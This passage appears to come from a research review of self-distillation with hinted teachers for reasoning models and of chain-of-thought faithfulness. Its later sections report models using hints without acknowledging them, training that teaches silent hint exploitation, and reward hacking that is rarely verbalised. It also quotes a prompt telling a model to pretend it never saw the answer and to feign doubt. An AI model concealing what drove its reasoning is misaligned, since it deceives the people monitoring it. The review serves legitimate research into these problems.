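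Training used attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 38,912, so accuracy might have fallen just because the models learned to reason more briefly. To check this, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model with the 8-billion-parameter model as its teacher, using the same short attempts. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when the teacher wasn't given the solution and fell to 35.0% when it was, so the short attempts alone can't explain the loss.

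How much this training hurts performance depends on the token limit. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better, because they wasted fewer tokens. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did as well as the originals or worse, and their traces averaged about 0.8 times the original length. The teacher, which is the untrained model with a solution in its prompt, also writes short traces, but it still succeeds because it can rely on the solution. The student learns to write short traces without having that solution.

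A smaller hint did less harm. When the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer, the students gained less at short limits and stayed closer to the original models at long ones. Robert and Qader, however, rank the bare answer as the riskiest hint because the student can't reconstruct it, though they warn that their ranking is only partly supported. On this evidence, the amount of reasoning a hint supplies matters more than whether it contains the answer.

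Kaur and colleagues also looked for points where a trace could change direction. They call a position a *fork* if the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 0.25, and a *lock* if that probability is above 0.65. As the hint given to a thinking model grew from nothing to a full solution, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5%, and that of locks rose from 69% to 77%. For an instruction-tuned model, which answers without a long thinking phase, the shares barely changed.

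Forks are closely related to trajectory anchoring, since both depend on how uncertain the next token is. They describe the teacher's predictions and don't show that the trained student has fewer forks. In matched student traces from before and after training, verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Only the drop in verification words is sizeable, so most of the lost deliberation comes from the traces being shorter. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't established what causes the loss of accuracy.

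The harm can also occur without shorter traces. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models by OPSD with thinking on for both teacher and student. Average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% while the traces became 17.9% longer. With thinking off for both, responses more than doubled in length and accuracy hardly changed, but the share of one model's responses containing "wait" fell from 31.6% to 18.2%, so a model can write more while correcting itself less. The training recipes differ in attempt length, learning rate and loss, so it is hard to tell why Kim and colleagues saw traces shrink and Li, Xue and colleagues saw them grow.

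### Why the teacher penalizes "wait"

*Pointwise mutual information* offers an explanation of which tokens the teacher favors. In self-distillation with a solution c, the signal for a next token v is

log( T(v) / S(v) ) = log( P(v | question, c, text so far) / P(v | question, text so far) )

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) identifies this as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. By Bayes' rule, it also equals

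log( P(c | question, text so far, v) / P(c | question, text so far) )

so the teacher rewards a token to the extent that the token is evidence for the solution. (The mutual information in Yang and colleagues' account of leakage is an average of the same kind of quantity.)

Suppose the student has correctly worked out that the coat's price rises to $50. It then gives "20%" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" a probability of 0.1. The teacher, whose input includes the next step of taking off 20%, gives them 0.9 and 0.02. The signal is log(0.9/0.6), or +0.41, for "20%" and log(0.02/0.1), or −1.61, for "Wait". Forward KL also raises the student's probability of "20%" and lowers its probability of "Wait".

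The paper tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's attempts at the 2025 AIME. The teacher strongly penalized "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". Kim and colleagues' measurements fit the same pattern. The mean KL divergence between teacher and student was 0.076 across common tokens, but about twice as high at "Wait" and almost seven times as high at "Hmm".

Penalizing "wait" does harm if the student was about to catch a mistake but not if the doubt was pointless, and having the solution doesn't always help the teacher distinguish the two cases. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, the student is heading for a wrong answer when it writes "But wait", and a teacher with the solution gives the two words signals of −1.96 and −4.97. In another trace, which reaches the right answer, the word "but" gets −12.70, meaning that the teacher gave it a probability about 300,000 times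 lower than the student did. These passages are hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it does damage.

The account predicts that hints which determine more of the next tokens will suppress more deliberation. Kaur and colleagues found a milder effect from a bare answer, and Kim and colleagues found one from a short write-up, which agrees with this prediction. But both results were compatible with the account from the start, and Robert and Qader note that no study has yet used it to predict which hints will be most harmful. The account also predicts only how a student's style will change, and whether the new style helps or hurts depends on the problems.

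### Fewer ways to reach the answer

A student can also lose valid methods. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied self-distillation in which the hint is one of the student's own successful attempts, as in SDPO. The student's most common method benefits twice, because it supplies most of these hints and because a teacher that has just read one method gives more probability to attempts that use that method.

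They compare the best possible student with the best possible result of reinforcement learning. With P(y) for the original probability of an attempt y and β for the strength of a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model,

Reinforcement learning: proportional to P(y) · exp( reward / β )

Self-distillation: proportional to P(y) · exp( average PMI / (1 + β) )

where PMI is the pointwise mutual information between the attempt and a hint, averaged over the possible hints. Two correct attempts have the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Self-distillation changes the ratio whenever the hints favor one of the two.

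Suppose a model starts the coat problem with "25% of 40" in 60% of attempts and by multiplying by 1.25 in 20%, both leading to the right answer. The rest are mistakes. Three-quarters of the successful attempts, and so of the hints, use the first method. Suppose a teacher that has seen the first method gives the three starts probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and one that has seen the second gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. With β = 0 for self-distillation and a very small β for reinforcement learning, the formulas give:

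| Start of the attempt | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Mistake | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Self-distillation raises the success rate from 80% to 94% and nearly halves the use of the second method. This shift does no harm on the coat problem, but it makes repeated attempts less likely to find the answer to a problem that only the second method can solve.

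To test this, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model find paths through graphs. The training graphs had both short and long valid routes to the target. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs on its first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved any more of them. When some routes were blocked, it solved none of the graphs. The model trained with GRPO didn't explore very widely either, and its exploration improved substantially only with an extra reward for diversity.

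Results on multiple-choice science questions were less extreme. Self-distillation had the better *pass@1*, the success rate of a single attempt, but additional attempts helped it less than they helped GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Robert and Qader report a pass@1 of 73.4% with self-distillation and 71.9% without it. *Pass@16*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, was 78.5% with self-distillation and 83.6% without it. They add that the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than the GRPO model. A model can therefore vary its wording a great deal while repeating the same few approaches, which makes entropy a poor check on whether it still explores.

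The hints here are the student's own successes. A fixed reference solution would pull the student toward its method, which the student might rarely use. Training on hinted attempts can even improve results when the student gets several tries at a problem, as it did in HDPO and DAIL, if the hints lead to solutions the student had never found. Losing diversity is a bigger risk on problems the student can already solve in several ways.

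### Where more confident reasoning scored better

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, SDPO improved performance on science questions, including chemistry questions, and the answers also became shorter and less hesitant. Suppressing doubt therefore doesn't always hurt performance.

Kim and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the problems are. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. A model trained on hundreds of examples of the same routine has little need to reconsider its steps. Their mathematics training set has 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from other sources.

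They tested this explanation by training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened the traces by up to a factor of eight. With 512, the shorter traces began to keep its training score below GRPO's. On new problems, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems. Because all the problems were in mathematics, these results support variety as the explanation better than a comparison of chemistry with mathematics could.

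Some hesitation is also unnecessary. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model with thinking on, GRPO reduced its uncertainty words too, and accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. A developer limited to a few thousand tokens per answer may prefer the shorter style even for mathematics, given Kaur and colleagues' results at small token limits.

There is less evidence on instruction-tuned models. Kaur and colleagues trained two of them on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One improved from 55.3% to 55.9% and the other from 48.8% to 49.4%. Of the matching thinking models, one fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, but the other rose from 67.9% to 69.5%, the largest gain of the four. Kaur and colleagues conclude that OPSD helps instruction-tuned models more reliably, but these differences are too small to show much.

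### Detecting which solutions the teacher saw

Knowing the answer in advance also has detectable effects specific to each training problem. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which problems and reference answers had been used to train a student. The students had trained by on-policy distillation, so only the teacher had seen the reference answers. For each student, Lu and colleagues took 1,024 problems with their answers, half from the training set.

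The obvious test for identifying training records is to check whether the student finds the reference answer unusually likely. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, this test ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training set 51.6% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Lu and colleagues give the student a problem with its reference answer and collect eight of its attempts. They then remove the answer and compare the student's probability for each token with those of eight similar models that never trained on the problem. In the mathematics experiment, the student gave a higher probability than all eight at only 7% of tokens. Of the tokens where its lead was largest, about 83% came from training problems. Across fifteen students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the method ranked the training record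 higher 87.5% of the time on average.

This method requires the problem and its answer, and the main version also requires the student's token probabilities. Lu and colleagues report that some detection is possible from the text alone. Detection is a privacy risk if, for example, a hospital's confidential annotations served as the reference answers, because an outsider who knew a case could find out whether the hospital had used it.

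The result gives some support to Yang and colleagues' view that training ties questions to their references, but it doesn't show that students can recall the references. It also doesn't show that the references caused the effect, because practicing on a question might have the same effect whatever the teacher saw. To test whether they did, researchers could train two students on the same questions with different reference solutions, then try to tell which student had which.

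## Does it work to tell the model not to mention the answer?

Developers who train on hinted traces often try to stop the traces from mentioning the hint. They tell the teacher to write as if it had never seen the answer, discard traces that contain telltale words, or subtract reward when those words appear. These measures are easy to apply, but a trace can be anchored to the answer without mentioning it.

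### Pretended doubt in SkillFactory

Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, combined an instruction with a word filter. They wanted small models to learn to check an answer and try again, without copying a stronger model. For each question, they drew many attempts from the model, had the same model judge each one, and kept the judgments that agreed with the known answer. They joined attempts and judgments into one long trace that always ends with a correct attempt, and fine-tuned the model on these traces before reinforcement learning.

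This requires at least one correct attempt per question. Some questions in OpenThoughts, a large public dataset, were too hard for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so Sprague and colleagues added prompts that contain the answer. One question asks for the perimeter of the triangle formed by one focus of an ellipse and the two points where a line through the other focus meets the curve. The prompt gives the answer, 20, as a hint and adds, "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer."

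The instructions also threaten a penalty for mentioning the hint. They tell the model to write "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" instead of saying that the hint points to a different answer, and then to work toward the hinted answer. A program then removes every response that contains the word "hint".

A response containing "since the answer must be 20" would still pass the filter. Sprague and colleagues don't report a leakage rate, so it is hard to tell how well the instruction worked before the filter removed the failures.

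The pretended doubt is a bigger problem. The perimeter is 20 because the distances from any point on this ellipse to the two foci add up to 10, and the triangle's sides include both distances for P and both for Q. Suppose the model counts only P's distances and gets 10. Because this doesn't match the answer it was given, it writes that something doesn't feel right, although nothing in its derivation raised the doubt. A student trained on this trace without the hint can learn to write that sentence but not when to write it. Kim and colleagues found that most expressions of doubt disappear when a model has the full solution. The SkillFactory prompt brings some of them back, but their timing still depends on the answer.

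(The judgments that follow each attempt are better in this respect, because the model writes them without the hint. The hints have a flaw of their own, since the answers come from another model, QwQ. A few are presumably wrong, and the model then has to argue its way to a mistake.)

### Six ways to prevent mentions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, measured how well different prompts prevent leakage. They train models to propose research ideas from a few related papers. The hint is a specification that a language model reverse-engineered from a published paper building on those papers. It describes what each earlier paper contributed, how the papers relate, and six or seven criteria that a good proposal should meet. In one of their methods, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes a proposal with the specification in its prompt, and is then trained on that proposal with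 the specification removed from the prompt.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of using the specification against a baseline that had no precautions. Each produced 50 outputs, five for each of ten problems. They searched the outputs for phrases such as "the rubric says" and read every output. A judge model scored each output by how many of the criteria it met.

| Strategy | What the model works from | Outputs flagged | Criteria met |
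|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The full specification | 50 of 50 | 84% |
| Persona | The specification, as the model's own expertise | 0 | 100% |
| Bottleneck | Single keywords | 0 | 52% |
| Quality characteristics | A list of qualities the output should have | 2 | 100% |
| Critique and edit | Its own first draft, then the specification | 2 | 100% |
| Uncertainty steering | The specification, in stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | 2 | 96% |
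| Weights only | The relative importance of the criteria | 1 | 70% |

The flagged outputs from the critique-and-edit and uncertainty-steering strategies were false alarms that used "criterion" in its ordinary academic sense. Excluding those, leakage was 0 to 2% for five of the strategies and 4% for the quality-characteristics strategy. Fifty outputs per strategy are too few to rank the strategies, since one that leaked 6% of the time would still produce 50 clean outputs about once in twenty tries. The baseline also had no prescribed output format, so the precautions may not account for all of the improvement.

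Even so, the drop from 100% is far too large to be chance. By contrast, Mendes and colleagues found that their Qwen3 models kept referring to the solution after being told not to. The results may differ because the best strategies here do more than forbid a mention. If the prompt presents the material as the model's own expertise, the model has no document to cite.

But the persona outputs met every criterion, and the criteria came from the paper whose idea the model was supposed to find for itself. The model was still using the whole specification, even though it no longer mentioned it. Chen and colleagues chose the persona prompt for their training data. On 924 papers from a later conference, the student met 10.9% of the criteria before training and 16.3% after. These are different problems from the ten in the comparison, but the gap between 16.3% and 100% suggests that most of what the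 hint contributed didn't carry over to the student. They checked for leakage only in the training data, not in what the trained student wrote.

### Less of the answer's wording, but not less of its influence

Peng and colleagues tested whether suppression makes the reasoning less dependent on the answer. They had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generate reasoning in reverse from finished responses, using one of three prompts. The neutral prompt asks only for the reasoning. The suppression prompt also tells the model three times not to state or hint at anything in the response. A stronger version also forbids any sign that the model has seen the response and warns that it will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

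They scored 5,000 traces for each prompt, on scales from 0 to 100. The last column comes from a check with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | Lexical anchoring | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Trajectory anchoring, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

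The ban reduced lexical anchoring, the overlap with the answer's words, by only 3 to 4%, so it did little to hide the answer. Trajectory anchoring, the drop in uncertainty about the next token when the answer is visible, rose by about 11% (from 0.315 to 0.347).

There are several reasons to be cautious about this increase, which was only about 2% with the larger model. The lexical scores are identical in the two sets of results, so the larger model probably rescored the same traces instead of writing new ones. Two other variants with "suppression" labels had slightly lower trajectory anchoring than the neutral prompt, at 0.304 and 0.299, though their traces made the answer easier to recover. An earlier version of the paper also reported an increase on a measure of how entropy varies along a trace, but Peng and colleagues explain that this result did not hold up after recalibration, and they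 replaced the measure. It is safer to conclude that telling the model to hide the answer did little or nothing to reduce the answer's influence.

### What happened to the students

To see how suppression affects training, Peng and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write traces for 100,000 questions under each prompt, then trained four smaller models on them. Scores fell most clearly on MultiChallenge, a set of 273 long conversations that tests whether a model remembers earlier information and keeps following earlier instructions. The table also includes 2025 AIME results for two of the smaller models.

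| Student and test | Neutral | Suppression | Stronger suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MultiChallenge | 38.2 | 35.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, MultiChallenge | 43.8 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MultiChallenge | 38.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
| NBG4-3B, MultiChallenge | 34.5 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

Suppression lowered the MultiChallenge scores of all four students, and the stronger prompt lowered them further each time. Any one of these differences could be noise, since even the largest drop, 5.2 points, amounts to 14 conversations. The pattern across all four is harder to attribute to chance. The AIME results are weaker evidence, because the smaller model lost nothing and the larger model's 7.5-point drop amounts to about two questions.

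Suppression usually helped a little on the other three benchmarks in the main comparison, which cover difficult user requests, emotional intelligence and precise instructions. Scores were higher than with the neutral prompt in 21 of 24 comparisons and at most 0.3 points lower in the other three, so the students did not do worse overall.

Peng and colleagues think that suppressed traces lack the coherence needed for long conversations. However, their emotional-intelligence test also uses conversations with several turns, and scores on it mostly rose. Alternatively, the ban may discourage the model from writing down details that its response will need. Learning this habit would hurt a student most on a test of remembering details. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

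### Ironic process or ordinary dependence?

Peng and colleagues explain the rise in trajectory anchoring with ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner set out in 1994. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are. A model that has to conceal an answer might similarly keep the answer active to check each token against it.

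They present this as a hypothesis and list some predictions. Under suppression, the model should pay more attention to the answer while writing the trace. The answer should also be easier to read from the model's internal activations, and altering the activations that represent it should change the trace more. They left testing these predictions to future work.

A simpler explanation is that avoiding a string requires conditioning on it. In the coat problem, the model has to avoid writing "40", and if the answer were 36, it would have to avoid "36". What it writes therefore depends on the answer, whether or not anything inside it resembles constant checking. The result may also look less like the student's own reasoning, because a student that works out the price will normally write "$40" immediately, while a model hiding the number has to write something like "which brings us back to where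 we started".

The way trajectory anchoring works could also explain some of the increase, though Peng and colleagues don't make this inference. Once "$40" appears in a trace, having it in the prompt as well makes little difference to the model. If the number never appears in the trace, a model without the answer in its prompt stays uncertain until the end. Leaving the number out of the trace can therefore raise the score even if the answer influenced the reasoning no more than before.

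The other measurements are weakly consistent with this explanation. Suppressed traces helped a model predict the answer about 2% less than neutral traces did at the halfway point, and 4 to 6% less by the end. If this explanation is right, most of the increase in trajectory anchoring should come from late in the traces. Comparing the scores at the five sampled positions would be an easy check.

### Penalizing the words during training

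Penaloza and colleagues built the ban into the reward for π-Distill, in which a teacher that sees hints shares its weights with a student that doesn't. They listed ten words and phrases, including "hint", "secret" and "correct tool calls", and subtracted 0.1 from an attempt's reward for each occurrence, on a task where the reward otherwise lies between −1 and 1.

The teacher leaked more as training went on with all three kinds of hint. The penalty slightly lowered the share of traces containing a listed word and did not noticeably change task performance.

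A penalty of this size is probably too small to outweigh the reward for success. GRPO can also cancel it. If all five attempts in a group mention the hint once, each attempt's reward and the group's mean both fall by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. The penalty affects training only when some attempts mention the hint more often than others.

The teacher mentioned its hint most often when the hint contained only the names of the tools, even though a hint with both names and arguments gave it more information. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has taken from its hint.

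Penaloza and colleagues also tested the student without a hint. The share of its traces containing a listed word did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps. At least in this setting, the student wasn't learning the behavior that the penalty targeted.

An instruction to conceal the hint can also end up in the trace. In a travel-planning trace printed to illustrate a different problem, the model writes, "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically," presumably repeating an instruction from its prompt. A student model trained on this text could learn to mention hints from the very instruction meant to prevent it.

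### What a clean keyword count can establish

Finding no mentions of a reference solution is still useful when the student trains on written traces. The student can't learn to mention one from those traces, so it is less likely to behave like Yang and colleagues' model, whose output expressed doubt about its own calculation because of a source it had invented. On-policy self-distillation has no teacher text to filter, so a developer would have to leave the relevant tokens out of the loss.

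Counting mentions of the answer can't establish that the model reasoned independently of it. Any such count would have missed the invented earbud exchange in Zou and colleagues' experiment. Discouraging a model from writing something in its trace can hide a behavior without removing it.

Peng and colleagues used a more direct test, in which they kept the question fixed, replaced the visible answer with a different one, and measured how much the trace changed. If the trace followed from the question alone, it would change no more than it does between two ordinary samples. They report this test for the neutral prompt and for their own method, but not for the suppression prompts, where it would show whether the model had stopped using the answer or only stopped mentioning it.

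## Is the resulting reasoning faithful?

There are three separate questions about faithfulness, and each needs its own test. The first is whether a trace depends on the visible answer, which swapping the answer can show. The second is whether that dependence is openly acknowledged in the trace. The third is whether a student trained on the trace reasons faithfully itself, without ever having the answer in its prompt.

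| Question | Whose trace | Hint in that model's prompt? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trace reveal that the model used the answer? | Teacher | Yes | Swap in a wrong answer, then look for an acknowledgement |
| Does the trace drive the model's answer? | Student | No | Change the trace and see whether the answer changes |
| Does the trace disclose a hint that the model is given later? | Student | Only during the test | Add a hint that changes the answer, then look for an acknowledgement |

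A student's reasoning traces can be faithful even if its teacher's are not. A teacher that doesn't disclose that it saw the reference solution may still write a sound derivation, and a student trained on such derivations may write out all the reasoning it uses.

### Teachers that use the answer silently

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a swap test on a teacher that normally has the correct answer in its prompt. The experimenters replaced that answer with a random wrong one and had the teacher write a full trace. The trace ended at the planted answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. On the coat problem, such a teacher would read that the answer is $42 and then find an argument for it.

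When the answer in the prompt is correct, as it normally is in training, the final answer doesn't show how the teacher reached it. A teacher that solves the problem and one that works backward from the given answer both end at $40, so a filter on the final answer keeps both traces.

Reading the traces may not reveal unfaithful reasoning either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that chose option E on a mathematics question. When given a hint toward the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

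They also tested automatic detectors on 1,303 traces that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. A GPT-4o-mini judge ranked a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one 83% of the time when the final answer was right, and 68% when it was wrong. Training traces that pass an answer check belong to the first group, which is easier to judge. However, the human labelers would presumably also label a flawless derivation of a hinted answer as faithful.

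Angdembay and colleagues advise caution about building a detector of unfaithful reasoning from traces in which a model was told to pick an answer first and justify it afterward. Patterns in the models' internal activations that identified these staged rationalizations didn't identify the traces that people had labeled unfaithful. Patterns from traces in which a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned did identify the labeled traces, though only for some models and data.

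In OPSD the teacher writes no trace, so the question doesn't arise there.

### Does the student's trace drive its answer?

Training a student on rationalizations doesn't automatically turn its own reasoning into rationalization, because the student has no reference solution to copy from. On a problem with several steps, its written steps are the most likely source of its answer. For example, after writing "25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to $50", it can use the 50 to calculate a 20% discount, even though the teacher already knew the answer when it wrote the same sentence.

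The risk is greater if the training traces give the answer before the work. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two pipelines that differ only in whether the model writing the traces can see the answer. Showing it the answer lowered the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points, and most of the drop came from traces that stated the answer early without deriving it. A student that copies this order has to answer before it has done the work, so it can only use the rest of its trace to justify a guess. The experiment measured accuracy, so the effect on faithfulness is an inference.

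Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions for a trace to carry the reasoning. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, so the trace nearly determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so someone who has read the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
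- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

Suppose the coat prompt contains a wrong hint, $42, and the model correctly derives $40 but then answers $42. The trace is incomplete because the hint influenced the answer directly rather than through the trace. If the model would answer $42 whatever the derivation contained, the trace is also unnecessary.

Necessity is difficult to measure. A common test removes steps one at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. Angdembay and colleagues found that, among traces with correct answers, the average change was smaller for those that people had labeled faithful (0.230) than for those labeled as rationalizations (0.405), the reverse of what the test should show. This is probably because a model that can solve the problem works out the answer again when a step is missing, so a student's ability could cause it to fail this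 test.

An early method, *SCOTT* (2023), trains students to answer according to their traces. Its teacher sees the correct answer and writes a rationale for it, much as in reverse generation. The teacher also writes a rationale for a wrong answer presented as correct. The student learns to give the wrong answer when it continues from the wrong rationale. On the coat problem, the student would learn to answer $42 after "up 25% and down 20% is up 5% overall".

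This should strengthen the link between trace and answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning in the trace sound. However, a keyword marks the wrong-answer examples, so the student might learn to follow its trace closely only when that keyword is present.

### Inventing a source and leaving one out

Most research on unfaithful reasoning is about omission, where a model uses something in its prompt without mentioning it. Every sentence in such a trace may be true, even though an important influence is missing. A student that cites "the reference solution" when its prompt contains none makes a false claim about its source. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) lists reference solutions, answer keys and hints among the absent sources that models trained with OPSD may cite.

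An invented source can still influence the answer. Yang and colleagues' model rechecked a calculation because of a quotation it had made up. Its trace correctly describes the quotation's effect but misstates its source, so the trace could meet Jia and colleagues' condition of necessity and still mislead a reader.

An omission makes reasoning look more independent than it was, while an invented citation can make it look less so. Someone checking for cheating might then conclude that the answer key had leaked and throw out a score the model had earned without help.

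Tests that only use prompts with hints can't detect invented citations. An evaluator has to give the model prompts without hints and count how often its traces claim to use one. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related measure, the share of hint-free responses in which a monitor correctly reports no influence from a hint. The paper leaves this measure out of its main scores because it varied little among the models tested. The measure would be worth reporting separately for student models trained on reference solutions.

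### Which prompt the trace is paired with

Whether a student learns to hide its use of hints probably depends on the prompt paired with each trace in training. STaR deletes the hint from the prompt, so although the teacher may have used the answer without saying so, the student never trains on a prompt that contains an answer followed by a trace that doesn't mention it.

The π-Distill runs with a penalty on mentions do contain that pattern. The highest-scoring attempts are those that use the hint in the teacher's prompt and don't mention it, and the teacher shares its weights with the student. (The penalty was weak, so this lesson may have been weak too.)

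| Method | Prompt used in training | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Question only | The hinted trace |
| OPSD | Question only | The informed teacher's next-token predictions |
| POPE and NuRL | Question plus hint, for some attempts | Correct answers, with or without a mention |
| π-Distill's teacher, with the penalty | Question plus hint | Correct answers without a mention |

This argument is an inference from what the training records contain. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a student trained on hidden reference solutions acknowledges a visible hint.

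The argument could be wrong in either direction. Training on thousands of derivations that never mention an outside source might make a model less likely to mention one. Or a student that has learned the phrase "the reference solution" might acknowledge real hints more often, only because it uses the phrase everywhere.

Related experiments suggest that the pairing of prompts and traces matters. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts with visible wrong hints, paired with traces that acknowledged the hints. The model's acknowledgement rate on kinds of hint absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 8% to 43%.

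Training can also teach a model to use hints without mentioning them. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to do this. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint.

Researchers could test this directly by training two students on the same traces, deleting the hints from one student's prompts and leaving them in the other's. They could then give both students visible hints and compare how often each one acknowledges them.

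### Acknowledgement tests

In an acknowledgement test, a model answers a question once without a hint and once with one in the prompt. If its answer changes to the hinted one, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges using the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these changed answers that the judge counts as acknowledged.

On the coat problem, the hint might be that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is $42. If a model changes its answer from $40 to $42 and its trace contains only the argument that the price goes up 5% overall, it has used the hint without mentioning it.

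Tests differ in how they guard against a model reaching the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model had answered correctly without them. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Anthropic published the best-known results on this question in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

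Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. Acknowledgement rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the task mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

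That last result is relevant to POPE and NuRL because rewarding only the answer was enough to make the model use hints without mentioning them, even with no penalty for mentioning them. However, the hints in POPE and NuRL are legitimate help with the problem, so the result may not carry over.

The 2025 rates describe two early reasoning models, and later measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than parameter count did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final responses, so the rate also depends on which text the judge reads.

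In August 2026, a replication of Anthropic's test covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All thirty still sometimes followed wrong hints, and all acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Young cites an earlier, more extreme case in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

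Results on correct hints matter more for training with reference solutions, because a reference solution is nearly always correct. They are also harder to interpret. Suppose a model wrongly answers $42 on its own, then gets $40 as a hint and writes a proper derivation of $40. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the test counts it as unfaithful, even though a reader can check every step and find no errors. A wrong hint, by contrast, conflicts with what the model would otherwise conclude, so the model has more reason to mention it.

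Chance explains part of the gap. A correct hint counts only when the model got the question wrong without it, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second try without the hint. When the experimenters dropped every question that a model solved in any of five unaided attempts, the median gap shrank to 19 points. The samples of correct hints were also small, with 14 to 63 questions on one benchmark for most of the Claude models.

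The newest Claude models and all of the GPT and Gemini models show users only a summary of their reasoning. A summary can leave out an acknowledgement that the full trace contained, so these models' acknowledgement rates aren't comparable with rates from full traces. Comparing correct and wrong hints within one model is safer, provided the summaries treat both the same way. They may not if the model mentions correct hints mainly in passing.

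Disclosure also changes during training. In July 2026, Dhoot gave wrong hints to an OLMo 3 model at four stages of training. Among the answers that followed the hint, the share that concealed it was lowest after supervised fine-tuning, at 43%. That share rose above 50% after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and barely changed after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stages differed in both data and method, so the results don't show which caused the changes.

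### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that acknowledgement tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model computes in parallel across many components, but a trace describes that computation as a linear sequence of words, so every trace leaves something out. What it includes may still be accurate.

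The first of their two kinds of evidence is a measure called *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, counting only traces that switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached about 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, increasing k hardly raised the score.

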